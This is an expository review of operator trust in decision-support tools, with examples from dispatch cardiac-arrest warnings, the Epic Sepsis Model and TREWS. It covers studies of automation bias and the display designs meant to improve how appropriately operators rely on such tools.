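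Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied whether false warnings make American air traffic controllers less responsive to genuine ones. They examined 495 software warnings that two aircraft might come too close, drawn from five control centres, and found that 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored genuine ones or took longer to respond. Controllers had often begun to redirect the aircraft before the warning appeared. They can check a warning by looking at both aircraft on radar, whereas a dispatcher can only listen to the caller.

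A tool can lose operators' trust by raising false alarms or by failing to warn them of a real emergency. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer used "compliance" for acting when a warning appears and "reliance" for taking no action when there is none, which is a narrower use of "reliance" than Lee and See's. On his account, false alarms mainly damage compliance, and missed emergencies mainly damage reliance. For example, a dispatcher who has sent crews to a string of healthy patients hesitates over the next warning, while one who has lost a patient without any warning goes back to asking every caller about breathing, even when the tool shows no warning.

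Operators' trust in a tool's alarms is not completely separate from their trust in its silence. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) had participants steer a tracking display while an imperfect aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid prone to misses appeared to affect only how far people relied on its silence. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both their response to its alarms and their reliance on its silence, and it hurt their overall performance more than the miss-prone aid did. People may assume that a tool that often gives false alarms also misses many failures, but a designer can lower a tool's alarm threshold to get more false alarms and fewer misses.

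Dispatchers have far more opportunity to learn about false alarms than about misses. The Copenhagen software gave about 26 false warnings for every cardiac arrest it missed, and only about one in a thousand calls without a warning was an arrest. A dispatcher could easily conclude from experience that a call without a warning is almost certainly not an arrest. That is true of the average call, but not when the caller's account already suggests an arrest.

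### The Epic Sepsis Model

American hospitals have long had well-documented problems with false alarms from the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

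*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis. Staff therefore had reason to doubt the model both when it raised an alert and when it didn't. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Healthcare IT News reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more cases.

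Doctors may have learned little even from a correct alert. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) writes that the model's reported success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers counted only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. An alert that appears after a doctor has begun looking for sepsis gives her no reason to value later alerts.

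In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose by 43% to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The nurses were right about the volume, but the study did not measure accuracy. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so more of the alerts may have been justified. Nurses may have objected to the workload as much as to the errors.

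AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* reports that Yale staff acknowledged only 13% of more than 140,000 Epic alerts in the first ten months of 2023. This figure points more directly to disuse, but the recap promotes a rival tool. Staff may also have read an alert and checked on the patient without acknowledging it, so the figure does not measure trust.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was in use at 731 hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the new version outperformed the original at all four health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the original. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis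 within the next 12 hours. Low positive predictive values are not unusual for sepsis alerts in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites values between 5.8% and 54%.

A hospital and its nurses can honestly reach very different views of a sepsis prediction tool if the hospital counts patients and the nurses count alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of the patients flagged by the model's second version had sepsis, but only about 4% of its individual alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each correct one. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. A manager who reads the 14.5% figure may think the nurses are too sceptical, even though their low opinion is roughly accurate for the alerts they see.

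### Trust without understanding

Clinicians at another American hospital came to trust a sepsis tool that none of them fully understood. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews by Johns Hopkins University researchers with 20 doctors and nurses who used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). The hospital had run it for at least six months, and staff had accepted it readily. Most could not explain how it differed from an ordinary set of rules. Some wrongly believed that it checked individual measurements against fixed limits, when it had learned patterns across many measurements.

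The clinicians said seeing the logic behind a particular alert would not change what they did. They trusted the system because they had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients. They also trusted it because a colleague or head of department recommended it, or because they had read how its developers tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled his own. Staff could ask the developers questions and adjust how readily the system gave alerts.

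TREWS also made it easier to learn from experience. At the clinicians' request, it gave an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so they could go to the bedside and check. In terms of the updating model, they got an outcome soon after most alerts. In later data from five hospitals, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of alerts, and 38% of the evaluated alerts were confirmed cases. TREWS also made a good first impression on clinicians compared with the hospital's previous alert, which was less reliable and kept prompting one doctor to reorder a blood test even after he had ruled out sepsis. However, waiting for a sign of organ dysfunction meant that staff lost some of the early warning such a system can offer.

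The Shanghai nurse wanted to know a tool's logic before she could use it with confidence, but the Johns Hopkins clinicians trusted theirs without knowing its logic. They may not have needed an explanation because they had spent months checking the tool's alerts at the bedside. But the Johns Hopkins study covered one hospital and interviewed people who already used the system, so those who had rejected it were probably underrepresented. The study's listed affiliations also include Bayesian Health, a company that sells the technology.

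Trust of this kind can be well placed but is not always reliable. A doctor who thinks TREWS only compares measurements with fixed limits might dismiss an alert because each measurement looks nearly normal, even though the combination is what matters. Recommendations have a similar weakness because a respected head of department can recommend a poor tool as persuasively as a good one.

Colleagues' stories can distort an operator's estimate of how often a tool's warnings are correct, even if every story is true. Suppose a dispatcher starts with an estimate of 50% and gives it as much weight as ten observed warnings. She then learns the outcomes of 20 warnings, four of them correct, which lowers her estimate to 9/30, or 30%. Hearing about one correct warning that a colleague ignored raises it to 32%. If five people tell her about that warning and she mistakes it for five separate cases, her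 estimate rises to 40% instead. Such stories are persuasive. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would convince them to act before symptoms appeared, some said a clinical trial, and others said seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

### Settled habit

Experience makes an operator's estimate slow to change, which is a disadvantage when the tool changes. Suppose a nurse has learned that 12% of 300 sepsis alerts were correct. With the same starting expectation, she estimates the tool's positive predictive value at 13.2%. The hospital then installs a version whose alerts are correct 24% of the time. After another 100 alerts, her estimate has risen only to 15.9%. If she had moved her estimate 2% of the way towards 100% after each correct alert and 2% of the way towards 0 after each incorrect one, it would have reached about 22.6%, though chance runs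 of correct or incorrect alerts would also have affected it more.

When the four health systems in the 2026 validation switched to Epic's second version, they left the rest of the alert procedure as it was. A nurse who had learned to dismiss the old alerts would have seen the new ones arrive in the same way, so she might not have known about the switch.

Some settled habits of using or ignoring a tool depend on the kind of case. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) examined emergency medical dispatchers who could let software assign ambulances automatically or choose the vehicles themselves. They used the software less for more complex events. Services buy such tools largely to help with complex events, so if the software did help with them, the services were losing that help where they most wanted it.

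One explanation is misplaced distrust. A tool's mistakes in complex events are memorable, and a dispatcher who has seen a few may take over whenever a case looks difficult, even though her own decisions also get worse in difficult cases. Research on clinicians and bail judges who overrode formulas gives this explanation some support.

The dispatchers may instead have known the software's limits. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes specialist dispatchers who add to the written details of a call by questioning the caller or getting live video from a bystander's phone. They may also need to check which resources are free before they decide. Wong, Hayes and Moore, in *What Makes Emergency Ambulance Command and Control Complex?*, drew on 38 factors identified in earlier work at two New Zealand dispatch centres. Assignment software is unlikely to account for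 all of them. A third possibility is that dispatchers choose a vehicle by hand because entering a complicated event into the software takes longer, which has little to do with trust.

A fall in use fits all three explanations. Suppose the software picks the best vehicle in 95% of simple events and 80% of complex ones. A dispatcher who trusts it less in complex events has judged it correctly, but whether she should follow it in those events depends on her own accuracy. If she would pick the best vehicle 85% of the time, she should choose for herself, and if only 70%, she should leave the choice to the software. To tell which is true, a service would have to compare her choices with the software's in events of the same complexity, and the study's finding about use does not include that comparison.

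Whether a dispatcher should override the software in a complex event probably depends on what makes the event complex. If the caller has just mentioned a locked gate or a second patient, the dispatcher knows something the software may not, and her choice is likely to be better. But if several emergencies are competing for a dozen ambulances, software that can compare every combination may well choose better, and a habit of overriding it would delay help to someone.

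## Why operators follow wrong advice, and what changes to the display achieve

An operator may know that her tool makes mistakes and still follow it when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Recent studies of this automation bias have mostly tested doctors on written cases or scans, and wrong advice often lowered their accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Designers have tried to limit these errors by changing the display, for example by adding a confidence figure or making the operator decide before seeing the advice. Some of these changes help, but most take seconds that a dispatcher may not have.

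### How a tool changes what the operator notices

Human-factors researchers call it complacency when people check a tool less often than its error rate warrants. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide their attention.

Dispatchers have to find the address, choose a vehicle and keep the caller calm while listening for signs of cardiac arrest. If software also checks the call for these signs, they can listen a little less closely. This is sensible most of the time, since only about one in a thousand calls in Copenhagen that produced no warning was an arrest, but dispatchers have no reason to notice the habit until the software misses an arrest.

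The tool's output also affects how a dispatcher interprets what she hears. If a caller says his father is "sort of" breathing, a dispatcher with a warning on her screen will probably suspect gasping, while one without it may take the answer as a yes and move on.

Anchoring is the pull of an early piece of information on later judgments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew when time was short.

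Checking would correct many such mistakes, but it takes time. Asking the caller to put a hand on her father's chest and count his breaths might take 10 or 15 seconds. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 dispatchers in Oslo, where regulations require the service to answer 90% of emergency calls within 10 seconds. Whether the dispatchers asked about a patient's medical history and medicines depended on how busy they were.

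The Oslo dispatchers also described following advice they had recognised as wrong. Their protocol lists symptoms and the response to each. If a patient met one of its criteria, one dispatcher said, "I don't care how little or how much I believe in it". A display that emphasised the evidence would not have changed this decision, because the dispatcher had already weighed the evidence and set it aside. All 15 dispatchers regarded the protocol as mandatory. Operators elsewhere may comply because they fear blame.

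Some apparent automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

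### Errors of commission and omission

An operator makes an error of commission when she acts on a tool's wrong output, and an error of omission when she misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in a simulated flight task (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Participants with a computer aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong instructions when instruments they knew to be completely reliable contradicted them.

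A Copenhagen dispatcher would make an error of commission if she sent a full response to a false warning without checking the caller's account, and an error of omission if she missed a cardiac arrest because no warning had appeared. The Copenhagen trial analysed only arrests that the software had flagged, so it could not detect these omissions. To find out whether dispatchers become less alert when the tool gives no warning, a service would have to compare them with dispatchers who don't have the tool.

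Most changes to a display affect only errors of commission. A confidence figure or an explanation beside a warning can't help in a call where no warning appears.

### The evacuation robot

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent fire. Each volunteer followed a robot, labelled as an emergency guide, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. While the volunteer read or completed a form behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Outside, the robot pointed to an unfamiliar doorway instead of the marked exit the volunteer had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed its directions, including those who had seen it enter the wrong room minutes earlier.

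The researchers then tested more serious robot failures with 16 more people. Some still followed the robot after it had visibly malfunctioned and an experimenter had told them it was broken. When it pointed into a dark room partly blocked by furniture, only two of six people went in, though two others stayed beside the robot. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, in total, 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, three left by the marked exit and two waited for further instructions.

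No comparison group faced the same choice without smoke, so the study does not establish that emergencies make people overtrust machines. The volunteers may have assumed that researchers would not give them a dangerous guide. Following the robot in the main experiment was also not clearly a mistake, since for all they knew the other doorway was a quicker way out. A dispatcher who has handled thousands of calls also has far more experience to draw on than someone choosing an exit once.

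Still, the experiment shows that people can remain willing to follow a machine that has recently failed, although Dietvorst's forecasting experiments might suggest otherwise. They were less willing to follow the robot when they could see for themselves that its advice was bad.

### Trials with wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial to see whether doctors would spot errors in advice from ChatGPT. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

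*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with the altered suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was also less accurate, by an adjusted 18.3 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some may never have seen an error.

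Both groups received AI advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice. It cannot distinguish doctors who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice from those who would have missed it anyway and only lacked the help of right advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured how clinicians performed alone. They gave 259 American clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, any of which might be present. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, the AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and three of these cases included at least one misleading score.

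The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to one of two displays. One showed all the scores, while the other replaced misleading scores with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions with misleading scores and a small share with correct scores, which the researchers included to imitate an imperfect filter.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
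|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians did worse with misleading scores than they did alone. Withholding those scores returned unnecessary treatment to its original level, but clinicians still failed to give needed treatment as often as when they saw the wrong scores. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message shown in their place expressed no opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took it to mean that the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. A dispatcher could misread a blank screen in the same way.

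Wrong advice can have much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

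Other studies also suggest that experience gives some protection. In Jabbour's study, misleading scores lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. *Stuck on Suggestions* links professional experience to less dependence on AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, wrong advice about ear infections misled medical students most and did not appear to mislead clinicians with at least 11 years' experience. But Dratsch's most experienced readers still lost 37 points, so a service can't rely on seniority alone.

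These experiments probably overstate how often wrong advice would mislead operators at work, because the researchers deliberately included many errors. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert had been right without the AI and then accepted its wrong estimate. The rate was about 7%, within the 6 to 11% range of earlier medical studies.

However, the doctors in these trials had much more time than a dispatcher has. Qazi's participants had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors took a median of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among Rosbach's pathologists, but it made the resulting errors larger.

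### When call workers rejected wrong scores

Operators at work sometimes do catch a tool's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Software gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong inputs in some cases, so the displayed score was too high or too low.

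The researchers later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the call workers' decisions. The scores influenced those decisions, but the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The call workers spoke to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could see facts that the faulty inputs had misrepresented. A technical fault can also produce a wrong score in an easy case, where a worker will readily notice a problem, whereas ordinary model errors tend to occur in hard cases, where the evidence misleads people too. A Copenhagen dispatcher is less able to spot an error because she relies on the same confusing call that the software analyses.

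The study was observational, so it cannot show exactly why workers did not follow the wrong scores. Some may have decided as they would have without any score. But the study is good evidence that people at work do not always follow the number they see, and it is a reason to preserve operators' access to information from outside the tool.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

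People working with an AI did better than people alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence did not significantly change the result.

Later trials with language models fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors who consulted AI, either before or after forming their own opinion, made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. The doctors who consulted AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

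For an emergency service, the comparison with people working alone is often the useful one, because no current dispatch tool can question the caller, coach chest compressions and take responsibility for the ambulance. A tool may therefore be worth having even if the dispatcher sometimes makes poor use of its advice. But the negative figure is a reason not to assume that a person's approval will remove the tool's errors and keep its strengths.

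### Stated confidence

Operators can use a confidence figure to see which outputs most need checking. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that missing an arrest is as bad as 28 false responses. A dispatcher should then override an average Copenhagen warning only on evidence at least six times as common in calls without an arrest as in calls with one. If the software instead showed a 60% probability of arrest, the evidence would have to be 42 times as common. At 5%, one and a half times as common would be enough.

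The figure helps only if it is accurate and the operator uses it. The Swedish dispatchers, for example, made little use of the difference between red and orange marks. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that people predicting incomes trusted a model more when its stated confidence was higher, but their decisions became no more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks, because without it they may doubt a prediction but be unable to improve it.

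Qazi's team obtained a more encouraging result in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a traffic light for each suggestion. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

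The colours came from the average judgement of three other language models, so they gave the doctors new evidence as well as a clearer display. A service that coloured its warnings using only the original model's confidence might gain less. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown.

A colour or a single number probably takes a second or two to read, so this is one of the least time-consuming changes. Producing a reliable confidence figure is harder, because a service would need to check the software's stated probabilities against real outcomes. Most developers of the dispatch models that Lee and colleagues reviewed had not done this.

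### Explanations

An explanation lets the operator check whether the tool's output is based on good evidence. If a cardiac arrest warning highlighted the words "he stopped breathing" and the dispatcher knew the caller was describing something that happened last year, she could dismiss the warning at once. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) suggests that the lack of explanations may have made Copenhagen dispatchers hesitant to rely on the software, although she notes that no study has investigated their reasons.

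Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer law school admission test questions with an AI's help (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021). Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better overall than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

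Jabbour's group found much the same with clinicians in an earlier trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Systematically biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%. When the software also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy was 9.1 points below the same baseline. The difference between the two drops could easily have been due to chance.

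The harm this does depends on the decision. Suppose an explanation makes dispatchers 10 percentage points more likely to follow each cardiac arrest warning, right or wrong. In 100 warnings, they would respond fully to about two more arrests and eight more false alarms. If a missed arrest is as bad as 28 false responses, catching the extra arrests would justify about 50 false responses, far more than the eight added. If a missed arrest is only as bad as four false responses, the explanation does slightly more harm than good. Even in the first case, instructing dispatchers to follow warnings more often would have the same effect without giving them anything extra to read.

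An explanation is useful when it helps people tell right advice from wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Finding a way through a large maze takes a lot of work, but a person can quickly see whether a highlighted route crosses a wall.

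Like the route through the maze, highlighted words from a call could help a dispatcher check the model's advice if she remembers what the caller meant. A list of the acoustic features that most influenced the model would not help, because she has no way to check it. Longer explanations also take more time to read. At about four words a second, a dispatcher reads ten highlighted words in two or three seconds and a 40-word explanation in ten. Ten seconds is half the average time between a warning and the dispatcher's recognition of a cardiac arrest in the Copenhagen trial.

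### The operator's judgement first

Designers can also ask operators to record their own judgement before they see the tool's. This makes them look at the evidence without the tool's answer in mind, and gives them a reason to look again if the two answers differ. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick response and makes a person think.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some participants chose first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with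 showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

Deciding before seeing an AI's advice can make people too reluctant to change their minds. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

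An operator's first judgement may also be wrong in the same way as the tool's. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's estimate sometimes matched a pathologist's mistake and so reinforced it. The researchers called this effect false confirmation and found that it was weaker under time pressure. The risk seems real in dispatch, where software and dispatchers often miss the same cardiac arrests.

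A dispatcher might record her judgement by pressing one of two buttons, which takes a second or two once she has decided. Waiting for her to decide causes a longer delay. In the Copenhagen trial, though, showing the warning saved dispatchers only about two seconds on average, if it saved any time at all.

A possible compromise is for the software to hold back its warning until the dispatcher has recorded a judgement, then show it only if she has not recognised an arrest. On the trial's figures, this would lose little speed and would prompt her to reconsider calls in which she had missed an arrest. The warning could also appear after a fixed time, so that an undecided dispatcher does not wait too long for it. No one has tested this design in real emergency calls, and a service would need to do so before relying on such small differences.

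### Forced pauses

A forced pause delays the tool's output or prevents the operator from acting on it for a fixed time. It is meant to give the operator time to examine the evidence, though she may just wait. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues cite work in which people missed fewer targets when computer prompts appeared only after they had searched the display themselves. They also note that forcing functions help people who enjoy thinking through problems more than those who do not.

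In an emergency, the pause itself may harm the patient. Suppose a ten-second pause after each Copenhagen warning delays chest compressions by ten seconds in every true arrest. In 100 warnings, about 18 are true, so the pauses add up to about three minutes without compressions. Suppose also that a missed arrest delays compressions by eight minutes, until the crew arrives, and that this is as bad as 28 false responses. Then the three minutes do as much harm as

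$$28 \times \frac{3}{8} \approx 10.5$$

false responses. The pause is worthwhile only if it prevents about 11 of the 82 false responses without causing dispatchers to miss more arrests. A 30-second pause, like the one Buçinca used, would have to prevent about 31. These numbers assume that each second of delay does equal harm, which is only roughly true, but they show how quickly a pause becomes expensive.

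A service can reduce the harm from delay by pausing only the decisions that can wait. A dispatcher could start coaching the caller immediately and take ten seconds to reconsider whether to divert a second vehicle from another patient. In the Swedish trial, where low-priority patients waited a median of 45 minutes, a 30-second pause before choosing among them would hardly matter. A short pause might also matter little when a police officer is deciding whether to stop someone because of an automated match, if nobody is in immediate danger.

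### Evidence without a verdict

A tool can also show the operator the evidence it has found without stating a conclusion, so she has to interpret the evidence herself. For example, it might show that the caller said "he's gone grey" and that there is a snoring sound in the background, instead of warning of a cardiac arrest.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested two displays with 27 pilots in simulated flights through icing conditions (*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, 2001). One group saw the aircraft's icing condition, a second saw instructions on how to respond, and a third had neither display. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots without a display, and the group given instructions did worst. The experiment is small, but the pilots had to act under time pressure,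 unlike the participants in most of the medical trials.

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a general version called evaluative AI, in which a tool shows the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Thao Le and colleagues tested this approach in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the tool than when it gave a recommendation, but they slightly underused it.

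For cardiac arrest, removing the verdict would discard useful information. A dispatcher who hears about a grey face and a snoring sound may not know that about one in six calls with a warning is an arrest, and she would have to judge how much each sign matters while talking to the caller. Reading two short items might take only three seconds, but weighing them could take longer. Removing the verdict seems better suited to decisions where the operator has more time and understands the evidence well.

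### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Designers use confidence figures, explanations and forced pauses to get operators to rely on a tool as much as is warranted. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers pursue this aim in many situations where it does not fit. They distinguish small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, in which people may not yet know what the options are or what they want to achieve.

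Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one. But that path has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was justified, but it did not help her consider whether to look for shelter, turn back or wait.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust requires a correct answer to judge the tool against, a stable goal and a fixed set of options. Large-world problems often lack all three. They want tools to help people identify their options and goals as well as choose among them. They acknowledge that people will find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in injury. They answer the objection that researchers only need a better mathematical definition of appropriate reliance by arguing that such definitions work once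 someone has settled what the decision is about.

The argument is weak for cardiac arrest warnings, because the patient either is or is not in cardiac arrest, a registry can usually confirm it later, and the dispatcher's main options are clear. Benk and Sokol themselves accept trust calibration for such problems.

It is stronger for the Swedish dispatchers, who have to choose among waiting patients when ambulances are scarce. The patient with the highest score might have a nurse next door who can watch him, while the patient with the second-highest score is alone on an icy pavement. Sending the ambulance to the second patient could be right even if the software estimated both patients' risks correctly. Knowing how accurate the score is would help the dispatcher, but she would also need to know which outcomes it predicts and how the service wants her to weigh other factors.

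## Measuring whether operators rely on a tool appropriately

Relying on a tool appropriately means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A service can easily ask its operators how much they trust a tool, or count how often they agree with it, but neither result shows whether they rely on it appropriately.

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers in 100 cases and is wrong in 20. Two operators, Ana and Beth, each override it ten times. Ana overrides at random, so on average two of her overrides correct an error and eight replace a right answer with a wrong one. She is also right in 72 of the 90 cases where she follows the tool, for a total of 74. Beth overrides only errors, so she keeps the tool's 80 right answers and adds ten, for a total of 90. Both agree with the tool 90% of the time, but Ana would have got more cases right by always following it.

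Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the range of accuracy possible at any rate of agreement. If a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, an operator who agrees with it 90% of the time can end with anywhere from 70 to 90 right answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show how an operator relies on the tool either. An operator who never overrides it ends with 80 right answers. One who overrides it 40 times, correcting all 20 errors but changing 20 right answers to wrong ones, also ends with 80, but only this operator needs help to override less.

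### Trust questionnaires

A typical questionnaire asks people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Researchers can tell whether that trust is well calibrated only by comparing the ratings with the tool's performance.

Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often, but their ratings explained about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, so a low rating may come from a careful operator. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment in which higher risk affected people's stated trust more than their reliance. None of the six studies they reviewed used a formal calibration analysis, such as checking stated probabilities against how often the predicted events happened.

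It would be more useful to ask operators what percentage of the tool's warnings they think are correct. If a dispatcher says half and the true figure is 18%, she trusts the tool too much. But a dispatcher who answers 18% may still be unable to tell which warnings are false.

### Agreement and switching

The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the tool's advice. It includes decisions the operator would have made without that advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the AI's advice.

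To avoid this problem, researchers ask people to decide, show them the advice and let them revise their decision. They can then calculate a switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to agree with the tool}}{\text{decisions that disagreed with it at first}}$$

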